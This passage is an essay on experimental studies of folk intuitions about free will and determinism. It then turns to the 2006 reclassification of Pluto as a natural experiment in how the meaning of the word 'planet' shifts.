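Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. In their story, scientists of the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a computer that can predict everything. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer predicts the minute at which he will rob a bank, and he robs it at that minute. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions*, report that some people in a pilot study rejected the story because they thought Jeremy must have free will. In the main study, the experimenters therefore first asked students whether such a computer was possible, and then told them to imagine it anyway. Most had said it was impossible. Of these students, 83% said Jeremy was blameworthy. When he saved a child instead, 88% said he was praiseworthy. Most also agreed that he acted of his own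 free will. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports similar results for a neutral action, going jogging.

A computer might predict what Jeremy does even if nothing made him do it. The same researchers therefore told another story, about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Fred grows up with the selfish Jerksons and thinks it is fine to get money by any means, while Barney grows up with the kindly Kindersons and values honesty. 60% of participants said Fred deserved blame when he did something wrong, and 64% said Barney deserved praise when he did something right.

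Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that such answers depend on having a particular person to judge. They asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. More than 90% of the students thought that our universe was more like B.

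The experimenters then asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read that a man in Universe A named Bill, who wants to be with his secretary, sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible. To check whether the longer story had made students forget which universe Bill lived in, the experimenters gave another group a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family, and 50% said he was fully morally responsible.

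Knobe points out that these answers contradict each other, since Bill can't be responsible in a universe where nobody is. No student gave both answers, because each was asked only one of the questions. But the experimenters assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have been alike. If 86% of students would say that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible and 72% would say that Bill is, then at least 58% would say both, sampling error aside. With the shorter story, the minimum is 36%. Students have long known what it is to hold someone responsible, so novelty can't explain these contradictions, though it might explain the ones about "catoblepas".

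### Anger at the murderer

Nichols and Knobe suggested that most people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, and that anger at someone like Bill stops them from applying it. They cited an experiment by Lerner and colleagues in which some participants watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager, and others watched abstract figures. Those who saw the bully later held careless people in unrelated stories more responsible than the other participants did.

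To test their suggestion, Nichols and Knobe compared two specific wrongdoers. Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, and Mark cheats on his taxes. When the stories took place in Universe A, 64% of participants said that Bill could be fully responsible, but only 23% said so of Mark. In Universe B, the figures were 95% and 89%.

| Story | Share holding the person responsible |
|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank, as a computer predicted | 83% |
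| Jeremy saves a child, as a computer predicted | 88% |
| Fred, whose genes and upbringing caused his values, does wrong | 60% |
| Barney, whose genes and upbringing caused his values, does right | 64% |
| Universe A: could anyone be fully responsible? | 14% |
| Universe A: Bill burns his family to death | 72% |
| Universe A: Bill stabs his family to death (one sentence) | 50% |
| Universe A: Bill rapes a stranger | 64% |
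| Universe A: Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% |

*Answers in the experiments by Nahmias and colleagues (first four rows) and by Nichols and Knobe.*

If Nichols and Knobe are right, the compatibilist answers are mistakes by people's own standards. But they also considered the possibility that emotion is a normal part of judging responsibility. People whose emotions are impaired by illness sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, which suggests that people would not judge better without feelings.

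Later evidence weakens the explanation from anger. Inarimori and colleagues describe a study in which people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that dulls emotional reactions also gave compatibilist answers about particular wrongdoers. A meta-analysis of 11 published and 19 unpublished studies found that emotion had a relatively small effect, though it confirmed the difference between abstract and concrete questions. Anger also can't explain why 88% of students praised Jeremy for saving a child.

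### Determinism and fate

Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued in 2010 that the answers to the abstract question are the mistaken ones. They think people take determinism to mean that their beliefs, wishes and decisions make no difference to what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this. In Universe A, earlier events cause a man's decision to have French fries, but he still has them because he decided to. If students misread Universe A as a place where decisions have no effects, they were right to conclude that nobody there is responsible, but we can't tell from this whether they are incompatibilists.

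The proposal fits the story of the fire, which shows Bill forming a plan and carrying it out, and so reminds readers that his decisions have effects. It fits Mark's story less well. Like Bill, Mark plans what he does, since he "arranges" to cheat on his taxes, as he has often done before, but 77% of participants denied that he could be fully responsible.

An incompatibilist can also argue that the apparent misreading results from the participant's incompatibilism, because someone who thinks that only an undetermined choice is a real choice will say that people in Universe A have no say in what they do. Nichols, who wrote about the proposal with David Rose, continued to think that the everyday conception of free will is incompatible with determinism. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could first ask whether the man would have had something else for lunch if he had decided to.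 Participants who say yes have understood that his decision mattered, and if most of them still deny that he is responsible, they are probably incompatibilists.

Adam Feltz and his colleagues think many compatibilist answers are equally misleading, because some people attribute free will to an agent whatever happens in the story. These people do so even in stories about fate, in which an action will happen regardless of the past, the laws of nature and anything the person wants. Someone who would call Jeremy free even then is not expressing a view about determinism when they call him free in the original story.

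A simpler possibility is that participants don't accept the story. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility*, told 2,381 people a version of the story about Bill and asked whether earlier events had brought the murder about, so that it had to happen. Contrary to the story, 736 of them (31%) said no. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute this to people's strong conviction that the real world is not like that. If 31% of the Utah students had also ignored the description of Universe A, and everyone in that 31% had held Bill responsible, about 59% of the remaining students would still have held him responsible. Failure to accept the story could therefore explain some of the compatibilist answers, but not most of them.

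### Twenty countries

In a 2010 study, Hagop Sarkissian and others put the abstract question about Universe A to people in four places. The share giving the incompatibilist answer was 75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong. The majority gave the same answer in all four places, unlike in the original experiment on the name "Gödel".

Hannikainen and colleagues instead gave concrete stories to 5,268 participants in 20 countries and 16 languages. Some read about Bill, who commits a murder. Events going back to the beginning of the universe completely caused his decision, so he could not have avoided it. Others read about Martin, who is deciding whether to kill a friend. Scientists have implanted a chip in his brain and will change his mind if he decides against it, but he decides on his own to kill the friend and they never interfere. Martin could not have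 avoided the murder either, but it still came from his own decision. Participants said whether the killer acted freely, how much control he had, how blameworthy he was and how much punishment he deserved.

After excluding people who had misunderstood the stories, the researchers found that participants tended to hold both killers responsible. Americans, Europeans and people from the Middle East attributed more freedom, control and blame to a killer who was the source of his own act, and thought he deserved more punishment. Whether he was the source made little difference to Asian participants. The researchers had predicted something like this from earlier findings that East Asians more often explain behaviour by the situation and Westerners by the person's character.

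The wording of the question mattered more than where participants lived. Majorities in four places said that nobody in Universe A could be responsible, but people in twenty countries tended to hold a particular murderer in such a universe responsible. In the terms used for other words, the answers are stable across cultures but not determinate, because they contradict each other. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, says that people in diverse cultures reject determinism, so the conflict is mainly about what would follow if determinism were true.

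Hannikainen and colleagues also gave participants a reflection test like the one in the study of the two boats. Across cultures, those who scored higher were more likely to treat free will as incompatible with determinism. This gives some support to the idea that compatibilist answers are first reactions. Higher scorers may also have read the description of the universe more carefully, though the researchers had removed the people who clearly misunderstood it.

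### Our world and another

Most of these questions concern an imaginary universe. To find out whether people would deny that free will exists, an experimenter needs to ask what they would say if determinism turned out to be true in ours. Adina Roskies and Nichols came closest in 2008, in an experiment described in First Things' *Big Science, Little Consequence*. They told some students in Utah that many eminent scientists have become convinced that past events completely cause every decision a person makes. They told others that many eminent scientists in a universe much like ours have become convinced of the same thing. The students then rated their agreement with the claim that moral responsibility is impossible. Those who read about the other universe agreed much more and were less likely to think that criminals there deserve blame.

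The causal-historical theory could explain this pattern, just as it explains why Tibby the robot is a cat only if all cats are robots. Suppose that "free will" refers to whatever ability people use when they choose. If scientists found that earlier events determine all our choices, people would still have free will, and it would be a determined ability. Someone who believes that choices in our universe are undetermined, as more than 90% of the earlier students did, could still deny that people in a determined universe have the same ability. The two groups in Utah would then have given consistent answers.

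There are other explanations. Roskies and Nichols note that people are readier to believe what they want to be true, and nobody wants to learn that they are never responsible for anything. Participants may also have doubted the eminent scientists, and they had more reason to do so about our own world, because most people think that choices in it are undetermined. Disbelief also spoiled the pilot study about XYZ. Nahmias and colleagues dealt with this by telling students to imagine the computer even if they thought it impossible, and a repeat of the Utah experiment could do the same.

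The stories by Nahmias and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In Jeremy's story, which is set in our own future, 83% to 88% of students held him responsible. In the twins' story, which is set in "a world where" genes and environment cause people's values, the figures were 60% and 64%. The difference is in the direction that Roskies and Nichols found, but the stories differ in other ways. For example, Fred's hard upbringing gives readers an ordinary excuse for him.

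Some people already believe that our world is deterministic. In studies by Viney and colleagues, which Nichols and Knobe cite, college students who were determinists were no less punitive than other students and no less likely to say that wrongdoers deserve punishment. These students had not given up the idea of responsibility, though some may never have considered whether it is compatible with determinism.

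Almost all of this evidence concerns responsibility, and people could keep holding each other responsible while giving up the phrase "free will". There is little evidence about the phrase itself. Most participants said that Jeremy acted of his own free will, but Nichols reports that in other studies, most participants who read about a determined universe said that people there do not have free will. None of these experiments asked participants to suppose that scientists had proved determinism true and to choose between "Free will does not exist" and "Free will exists, but it isn't what we thought". An experimenter could ask them to make that choice, and also to write the newspaper headline.

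### Can "free will exists" be both true and false?

Nichols thinks that "free will exists" and "free will does not exist" could both be right. He made the argument in *Free Will and Error* (2013) and developed it in his book *Bound* (2015). He assumes that people ordinarily take free will to involve undetermined choices, and that there are no such choices, but argues that free will could still exist. People went on believing in whales after learning that they were not fish, although they stopped believing in witches after learning that nobody had magical powers.

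Nichols's explanation extends his ambiguity view of natural kind words to "free will". On the descriptive convention, nothing fits the usual beliefs about free will, so "Free will does not exist" is true. On the causal-historical convention, the phrase refers to whatever people have been talking about all along, and "Free will isn't what we thought" is true. Nichols relies on the catoblepas experiments, which he takes to show that different kinds of sentence call for different conventions. He thinks practical interests can decide which convention to adopt. It would be uncharitable to read the philosopher Galen Strawson causal-historically when he says that there is no free will, or to read Manuel Vargas descriptively when he says that free will isn't what we thought.

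The catoblepas results are weak support, since some of them have simpler explanations. The experiments on responsibility provide another test. If the kind of sentence selected the convention, similar sentences about Mark and Bill should have produced similar answers, but participants said yes 23% of the time for Mark and 64% for Bill. Practical interests could explain the difference, because people care more about holding a rapist like Bill responsible than a tax cheat like Mark. However, the meta-analysis found only a small effect of emotion, so if Nichols's view relied on strong feelings to select the convention, it would explain little of the variation.

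Nichols also has to assume that undetermined choice is part of what people mean by "free will", not just something they believe about it. Believing that whales are fish did not make being a fish part of the meaning of "whale". *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility* summarises a psychological model in which free will ordinarily means choice that internal and external circumstances do not constrain. That could mean that nothing causes the choice, or only that nothing such as an addiction or a threat interferes with it. On the second reading, we would not need to eliminate anything about free will if determinism were true.

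A reviewer of *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Nichols's view changes how people may talk but not how they should live. Nichols defends blame, moral anger and retributive punishment whichever convention is in use, so someone who accepts his view could say "There is no free will" and go on punishing as before. The reviewer adds that Nichols has not shown that people lack undetermined choices. Nichols argues that people believe in such choices only because they can't detect the causes of their decisions by introspection, which shows that the belief is unjustified but not that it is false. McCormick (2017), in *Why we should(n’t) be discretionists about free will*, doubts that Nichols can consistently hold both that each side speaks truly and that their different practical interests dissolve the dispute.

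### Naming a feeling

The causal-historical convention preserves free will only if the phrase was first attached to something real. Caruso (2015) argues in *Free will eliminativism* that it probably wasn't. Nobody can point at free will and name it, as someone could with a whale. Caruso proposes that people introduced the phrase for the feeling of choosing freely, which they knew from their own experience. He and Nichols both think this is a feeling of making an undetermined choice. If there are no such choices, the feeling is an illusion, the naming failed and "free will" refers to nothing on either convention.

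Caruso's main argument is a thought experiment about people who respond to reasons as we do but never feel that they are acting freely, like patients with anarchic hand syndrome, whose hand moves without their feeling that they move it. Caruso thinks that such people would never have come up with the idea of free will. Acting voluntarily would not be enough to give them the idea, because people can act voluntarily without feeling that they are acting freely. Users of a Ouija board, for example, spell out words and sincerely deny that they are moving the pointer.

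Caruso also considers the rival proposal that "free will" was attached to whatever ability justifies praise and blame. According to Tamler Sommers, some societies with strong codes of honour punish relatives of a wrongdoer who had no control over the offence. If practices of blame differ this much, Caruso argues, they don't pick out one ability that the phrase could have named. This is a problem for anyone who wants "free will" to have a single referent everywhere, but an English speaker could reply that the English phrase need only have been attached to the ability that justified blame among English speakers.

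Caruso may be right that the feeling of choosing freely led people to the idea of free will, but "free will" could still refer to the real process that produces the feeling, even though the feeling misrepresents it. Similarly, gold would still exist if people discovered that its yellow look was an illusion. Caruso cites Kripke's view that people fix the reference of "pain" by how pain feels. But a pain exists whenever someone feels it, so if "free will" worked the same way, free will would exist too.

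The Utah experiment gives some evidence against Caruso, because students were much less willing to deny that people are responsible when the scientists' claim was about our own world. If "free will" referred to undetermined choice, and students thought that responsibility required free will, the discovery that nobody makes such choices should have counted against responsibility in our world as much as in any other. Caruso could reply that the students did not believe the scientists, and the published design can't rule that out.

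McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, objects that Caruso has tacitly added a description to the causal-historical theory. If people named the kind of agency they were experiencing, their belief that it was undetermined should not matter, just as it doesn't matter that the people who named whales thought they were fish. Even if the experience is mostly of undetermined choice, it may also include features that are compatible with determinism, and "free will" could have been attached to those.

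McCormick adds that even if the first users of "free will" tried to name something that does not exist, later speakers could attach the phrase to a closely related ability that people do have, much as "Madagascar" came to name an island. McCormick credits this idea to Vargas, whose view, called revisionism, is that people can be free and responsible even though they have been wrong about what that involves. Eliminativists would then be right only about the original meaning.

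Vargas recommends a way of thinking rather than describing how people think, so survey results can't refute his view. They do suggest how much people would have to change their thinking to adopt it. Most people already hold Jeremy responsible, so they would need no persuading about particular cases. But they would have to give up the general principle, endorsed by 86% of the Utah students, that nobody could be fully responsible in a universe like A.

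### Witches and war crimes

McCormick also thinks that even if Nichols is right that both conventions are available, people should choose the one on which free will exists. Her argument begins with the Salem witch trials. Anne is accused of witchcraft, and her friend says that there are no witches. A scholar of pagan medicine, who uses "witch" for village healers, says that there are witches and that Anne is one. On Nichols's view both could be right, but the scholar's remark might get Anne killed. McCormick concludes that because saving innocent people matters more than learning about herbs, everyone in Salem should have used "witch" descriptively and said that witches do not exist.

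McCormick thinks the more important interest favours the opposite choice for "free will". Eliminativists worry about punishing people who do not deserve it, and preservationists worry about the victims of wrongdoing. She imagines an autocrat named Vlad on trial for ordering attacks on civilians. A survivor named Yulia testifies that he acted freely and is to blame, and his lawyers reply that nobody has free will. The tribunal can't find both that he is responsible and that he isn't. McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia, because refusing to hold Vlad responsible would confirm his implied claim that his victims do not matter.

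Eliminativists need not let Vlad go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, sceptics would give up retribution and severe punishments such as the death penalty, but would still allow sanctions that incapacitate, rehabilitate or deter offenders. The disagreement is then about whether a tribunal that locks Vlad up for everyone's safety, without saying that he deserves it, has done enough for Yulia. McCormick says she can see no way to justify such a result to Yulia that would not feel like a further assault on her value.

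Her argument also concerns what people ought to mean. The answers about Bill and Mark show how often a person who denies free will in general would side with Yulia, but not that speakers choose their words by weighing interests in this way. Most of the students who rejected responsibility in Universe A would presumably have held Bill responsible, and an experimenter who put Vlad in that universe should expect the same result.

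## What happened to the word "planet" when Pluto was reclassified?

The reclassification of Pluto is a natural experiment, an event outside the laboratory whose effects researchers can look for afterwards. Astronomers made an awkward discovery, and an official body then announced which things the word "planet" covered. Experimenters who study "free will", by contrast, have to ask people to imagine that scientists have proved determinism true.

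### Planet X

In 1905 the American astronomer Percival Lowell began a formal search for a ninth planet, which he called Planet X. According to NDTV's *NASA Chief Calls For Making Pluto A Planet Again*, he inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Lowell died in 1916 without finding it. In February 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, a 24-year-old assistant at Lowell's observatory in Arizona, compared two photographs of the sky taken days apart and noticed a dot that had moved. The observatory announced the new planet that March and called it Pluto, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Once the Solar System’s Ninth Planet, Pluto Was Reclassified 20 Years Ago*.

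Astronomers at first thought Pluto's mass was close to Earth's. By 1976 their estimate had fallen to about a tenth of that, roughly the mass of Mars. As *Historical Reflections on the Work of IAU Commission 4 (Ephemerides)* (2015) explains, they eventually realised that Tombaugh had found Pluto near the predicted position by luck.

If "Planet X" meant the body disturbing Uranus, Tombaugh had not found it. But "Pluto" was a name for the dot on his photographs, and astronomers kept using it for the same object after learning that they had been wrong about its mass and its connection with Lowell's prediction, as the causal-historical theory of names predicts. A descriptivist could reply that astronomers always had another description available, such as "the object that Tombaugh photographed", and that Pluto has always fit it.

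### Eris

From 1992, astronomers found many icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, a region beyond Neptune. In 2005 Mike Brown, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, discovered another, now called Eris. It is slightly smaller than Pluto but about a third more massive, according to Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris was not, or how many other bodies would also count.

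"Planet" now had two main candidate extensions, or sets of things it could apply to. One was the eight bodies that dominate their orbits, from Mercury to Neptune. The other was every body massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, which would add dozens of small worlds. The nine planets people had learned at school matched neither set. Someone could have kept exactly those nine by setting a minimum diameter just below Pluto's, but they would have been choosing the number to get that result.

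The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, also had a practical problem. It used a separate procedure for naming small bodies, and its president, Ron Ekers, said it could not name Eris until it had decided whether Eris was a planet. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moons Are Planets* that the IAU should have changed the procedure and left the meaning of "planet" alone.

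### The vote in Prague

An IAU working group set up in 2004 failed to agree on a definition. In 2006 the IAU appointed a new committee, which included historians, writers and educators as well as scientists. Its draft would have raised the number of planets to twelve by adding Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's largest moon, Charon.

The IAU's rules required it to publish scientific proposals months in advance, but its leaders kept this one secret until the General Assembly had begun in Prague in August. Ekers later said they had feared media pressure, and accepted that the secrecy "may have been a wrong decision". The draft angered many dynamicists, astronomers who study how bodies move under gravity, because its definition did not depend on whether a body dominates its orbit. In about four days, a group led mainly by dynamicists wrote an alternative and brought it to a vote.

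Under the definition that the IAU adopted on 24 August 2006, a planet is a celestial body that

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto fails the third criterion because it shares its region with other bodies in the Kuiper Belt. The IAU put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", which meet the first two criteria but not the third and are not moons. Despite the name, the IAU does not count dwarf planets as planets. A footnote lists the eight planets by name.

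| Resolution | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | The three criteria, giving eight planets | Passed without a count |
| 5B | Call the eight "classical planets" | Rejected, with 91 in favour |
| 6A | Make Pluto the prototype of a new class of bodies beyond Neptune | Passed, 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions |
| 6B | Call that class "plutonian objects" | Rejected, 183 to 186 |

*Votes on 24 August 2006, as the IAU (2006) reported them.*

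Resolution 5B would have allowed dwarf planets to count as a second kind of planet, alongside the classical planets. Its defeat is the clearest evidence that the majority did not want Pluto to count as a planet.

Witnesses disagree about the margin of the main vote. The IAU reported "a great majority", and others estimated two to one. Owen Gingerich, the historian of astronomy who chaired the committee, watched online and remembered a margin of about six votes in 400. He may have been thinking of the vote on 6B, which failed by three votes. But Metzger and colleagues say that photographs of the main vote do not show an overwhelming majority. Only 411 members voted or abstained on 6A, about one in six of the more than 2,500 astronomers who had attended the Assembly. Many planetary geologists did not belong to the IAU.

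### Scientists who went on saying "planet"

Sarma, Baruah and Sarma (2008) wrote in *IAU Planet Definition* that a group of scientists had "raised the banner of revolt". Alan Stern, a prominent critic of the reclassification who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, says that planetary scientists routinely call dwarf planets "planets" in their papers, and that "a chihuahua is still a dog".

Some of the critics proposed a geophysical definition, which classifies bodies by their own features, such as shape and surface geology, regardless of what they orbit. Under this definition, Pluto and about 110 other bodies, including the Moon, are planets, according to Tech Briefs. BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again* cites a December 2025 study that puts the total at 150.

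| Definition | Number of planets | Pluto | Ceres | The Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAU, rejected draft | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IAU, adopted | 8 | No | No | No |
| Geophysical | More than 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*What each definition counts as a planet in the Solar System.*

Metzger and colleagues show that calling the Moon a planet is an old idea. Before Copernicus, Europeans counted seven planets, including the Sun and the Moon. Galileo called Jupiter's moons planets, and later astronomers did the same with the moons of Saturn and Uranus. The team argues that astronomers adopted the narrower meaning, which excludes moons, in the early twentieth century from the public, who liked to think of the planets as few and orderly.

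Asteroids were also once classified as planets. In *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018) searched two centuries of publications and found only one scientist before the recent dispute, William Herschel in 1802, who had used shared orbits as an argument against calling asteroids planets. Defenders of the IAU's definition often give this as the reason astronomers stopped counting Ceres as a planet in the nineteenth century. But astronomers went on calling asteroids planets long after they had found hundreds. In 1867 one writer announced that a discovery had brought the number of "known primary planets" to a hundred.

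To find out when the usage changed, the team compared the number of papers containing "small planet" or "minor planet" with the number containing "asteroid". The ratio averaged about 44% from 1801 to 1957, then dropped to 11% within about five years. German publications show a similar drop. By then researchers thought that many asteroids were fragments of larger bodies, and the team concludes that astronomers changed their usage because asteroids had turned out to be a different sort of object from planets.

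These counts are useful because they record how scientists used a word when nobody was asking them about it, as elicited production does in experiments. But "minor planet" need not imply "planet", just as "dwarf planet" does not in the IAU's usage. The passages the team quotes are better evidence, and some of them suggest that the word had two meanings. In 1951 an American science magazine said that thousands of planets circle the Sun, but that it was "still quite right" to call nine of them the chief ones. Several of the researchers, including Stern, also want Pluto to count as a planet, so they had a stake in the result.

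### Putting numbers on the definition

Other critics accept the IAU's list of eight planets but think its definition is flawed. In *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) object that it doesn't specify how round a planet must be or how clear its neighbourhood must be, and that it excludes all planets orbiting other stars. An IAU commission issued a working definition for those planets in 2018, but took the lower limit from the 2006 definition, which had never set one precisely.

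Margot and colleagues measure a body's ability to clear its orbit by dividing its mass by the mass it would need to clear the zone around it in 10 billion years. For bodies orbiting the Sun, the result is

Π = 807 × *m* ÷ *a*^(9/8),

where *m* is the body's mass in Earth masses and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1. A body that scores more than 1 can clear its zone. Earth scores 807. The score falls with distance because a distant body needs more mass to clear its larger and slower orbit.

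At Pluto's distance from the Sun, about 40 times Earth's, Earth would still score about 13 and count as a planet. A body with a tenth of Earth's mass, as astronomers in 1976 thought Pluto had, would score about 1.3 and just qualify. So Pluto's reclassification partly corrected a factual mistake about its mass. Had the old estimate been right, Pluto would have met this version of the third criterion, whatever else astronomers found in the Kuiper Belt.

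Margot and colleagues also gave the scores of the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun to an algorithm that sorts data into groups without a preset dividing line. It put the eight planets in one group and the rest in another, with a gap of three orders of magnitude between them. This is good evidence of a real division in the Solar System, but it doesn't show that "planet" refers to the bodies on one side of it. When the team used mass alone, three groups fitted as well as two, with the four giant planets separate from the four rocky ones, and nobody concludes from this that Earth is not a planet. A geologist who sorted bodies by surface activity might well group Pluto with Earth. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025), which compares mass with size, groups Pluto with moons.

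The simpler of the team's two proposals defines a planet as a body that orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs or stellar remnants and has a mass between 10²³ kg and 13 times that of Jupiter. It drops the requirement that a planet be round, as astronomers cannot observe roundness on distant worlds. According to UCLA's *Scientific definition of a planet says it must orbit our sun*, Margot planned to present the idea at the IAU's General Assembly in August 2024. The IAU had not replaced its definition by August 2026, and its next General Assembly is in 2027.

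### Museums, schools and polls

The American Museum of Natural History in New York left Pluto out of its display of the planets in 2000, six years before the IAU vote. NOVA's *Hate Mail from Third Graders* recounts that after the *New York Times* put the story on its front page in January 2001, protests filled Neil deGrasse Tyson's inbox for years. So some of the public anger came before the vote.

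Schools mostly adopted the new classification. Metzger and colleagues, who regret this, report that science textbooks now present the IAU's definition. In 2026 the children's magazine Time for Kids explained why the IAU reclassified Pluto and added that some people want it to reconsider.

Adults have been slower to accept the change. YouGov's *Pluto still seen as a planet* (2015) reports a poll taken just before New Horizons flew past Pluto in July 2015, in which 55% of Americans said Pluto was a planet and 35% said it was "something else". Adults under 30, who were about 9 to 20 when Pluto was reclassified, were almost evenly divided, with 40% saying it was a planet and 42% saying it was not.

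The closest thing to a repeated poll comes from Britain. YouGov (2018) asked 2,865 adults what they "personally consider Pluto to be", and YouGov (2025) asked 6,357 the same question. No answer got more than 55% in the first poll or 50% in the second. Any shift could come from a change in the question's introduction. In 2018 respondents read that some scientists now thought the rationale for the 2006 decision "was not valid", and in 2025 they read only that Pluto's status was still under debate.

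In an April 2026 survey of 1,000 registered American voters, 65% said Pluto should still be considered a planet, 16% said it should not, and 19% were not sure (Napolitan News Service, *65% Say Pluto Should Still Be a Planet*, 2026). Voters under 35, who were 15 or younger when the IAU made its decision, were the most likely to say no, but only 23% did.

The two American polls don't show a rise from 55% to 65%, because they came from different companies and sampled different populations, and the voters in 2026 first read a short history of the controversy. They also answered a different question. Someone who thinks that Pluto *should* be a planet may accept that, as people now use the word, it isn't one. To study reference, it would be better to ask whether "There are nine planets" is true, and then whether "There are eight planets" is true. None of these polls asked the same person both questions.

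People's unprompted usage is mixed too. Smithsonian magazine's anniversary article calls Pluto a dwarf planet in the text but refers to "the planet's signature heart-shaped feature" in a caption. A New Horizons geologist quoted in the article calls Pluto "the planet" when describing its surface. A May 2026 YouGov poll on Americans' favourite planets included Pluto as an option, and 7% chose it, one point more than chose Venus.

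### NASA's administrator joins in

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, has campaigned to reverse the decision. In a newspaper interview in March 2026 he said he fully supported President Trump's making Pluto "great again". Science Friday's *Should Pluto be a planet again?* (2026) reported that he wanted Trump to do so by executive order. On 28 April Isaacman told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet again'", that NASA was working on papers to reopen the question among scientists, and that Tombaugh deserved the credit he had once received. n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) describes his main concern as national honour, since Pluto was the only planet discovered by an American.

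Scientific American replied that the IAU, not NASA, is responsible for classifying Pluto. Scientists had mostly stopped arguing about who had the authority to decide, but a presidential order would raise the question again. An order could presumably change what federal agencies write, and NASA's web page on Pluto, last revised in April 2025, still lists it as a dwarf planet. But an order would not bind astronomers elsewhere, just as the IAU cannot bind Stern. Brown (2026), in *Pluto still isn’t a planet*, published on the twentieth anniversary of the vote, attributes the wish to reverse it more to nostalgia than to science.

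### Discovery or decision?

Both sides compare Pluto with whales, which people once classified as fish. Metzger and colleagues use the example to argue that scientists should correct a popular classification, and think that the public would accept over a hundred planets if scientists explained why. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, draws the opposite conclusion about Pluto, arguing that history helps to mark off natural categories. The comparison can't settle the dispute, because it shows only that people sometimes give up an old classification for a better one, not which classification of planets is better.

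Theories of reference do not settle the matter either. The first things people called planets included the Sun and the Moon, which have no relevant nature in common with Jupiter, so a causal theorist cannot say that "planet" refers to whatever shares the inner nature of those first examples. The theorist has to say that astronomers later gave the word a new reference, and then explain whether it was to bodies that orbit the Sun or to bodies with a certain make-up. A descriptivist has to choose between the corresponding descriptions. Before Eris was discovered, nobody had to choose, because astronomers with different ideas of what a planet is could all give the same list of nine.

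Metzger and colleagues cite two scholars who give different accounts of how scientists used "planet" before 2006. Brusse argued in 2016 that astronomers had long used the word with several overlapping meanings without noticing, and that the dispute was so fierce because this suddenly came to light in 2006. Messeri argued in 2010 that the looseness was useful because it let different kinds of scientists discuss planets without agreeing on a definition, and that the IAU's vote disrupted this.

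People's choice of words suggests that they regard the IAU's verdict as a decision more than a discovery. Newspapers wrote that the IAU had "demoted" Pluto, and NASA's page explains why Pluto is "no longer a planet". If people thought astronomers had found out what "planet" referred to all along, they would naturally say that Pluto had never been one. Nobody says that whales are no longer fish, because people think that whales never were. In 2006, a visitor to Lowell's observatory asked the staff whether they were all right, "because they took your planet away". This evidence is only a remark and a few headlines, but an experimenter could easily ask people whether someone who said "Pluto is a planet" in 1990 was mistaken.

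If the reclassification was a decision, the continuing dispute is best understood as a negotiation over what the word should mean. Stern and Brown don't disagree in any important way about Pluto's mass, orbit or glaciers. As Plunkett and Sundell argued about moral disputes, people can disagree by pressing for different uses of the same word. People often defend their preferred use of "planet" by pointing to its consequences. The scientists who proposed the geophysical definition complained that the public assumes "alleged 'non-planets'" are not interesting enough to explore. Metzger and colleagues want a classification that helps scientists explain how worlds develop geologically, Margot and colleagues want one that helps explain how bodies come to dominate their orbits, and Isaacman wants Tombaugh to receive credit.

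A negotiation over a word's meaning can end with both uses surviving. Metzger and colleagues point out that a green bean is a fruit to a botanist but not to a cook, and that this does no harm. They reject such a compromise for "planet" because they think the popular meaning has replaced the scientific one in the IAU's own definition. Yet the word has ended up with roughly such a split. The IAU described its resolution as the definition "for the IAU usage", and it settled the matter for that usage. The IAU could name Eris, and textbook writers had a list to print. Nobody could make geologists who study Pluto adopt the definition, and they kept using the word as before.

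### What one case can show

Pluto's case refutes the simple view of deference, that ordinary speakers apply a word to whatever recognised experts say it covers. Nearly twenty years after the experts ruled, most American voters, having just read about the ruling, said that Pluto should still be a planet. But Pluto's case can't show how common such resistance is. The experts themselves were divided, so a respondent who rejected the IAU's ruling may have been siding with Stern. Some people also like Pluto for reasons unrelated to astronomy, such as its American discoverer and Disney's dog. And nobody appears to have asked the public the same question before and after the vote in August 2006, so there is no baseline for measuring its effect.

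Asteroids are a partial comparison, because astronomers stopped calling them planets within a few years in the 1950s without a vote. Metzger and colleagues conclude that scientists should let such changes happen through usage. But they counted uses in scientific papers, not among the public, and most people had probably never thought of asteroids as planets, so they had no habit to change. "Jade" differs from "planet" in another way, since the mineralogists who distinguished its two minerals did not ask jewellers to change their vocabulary.

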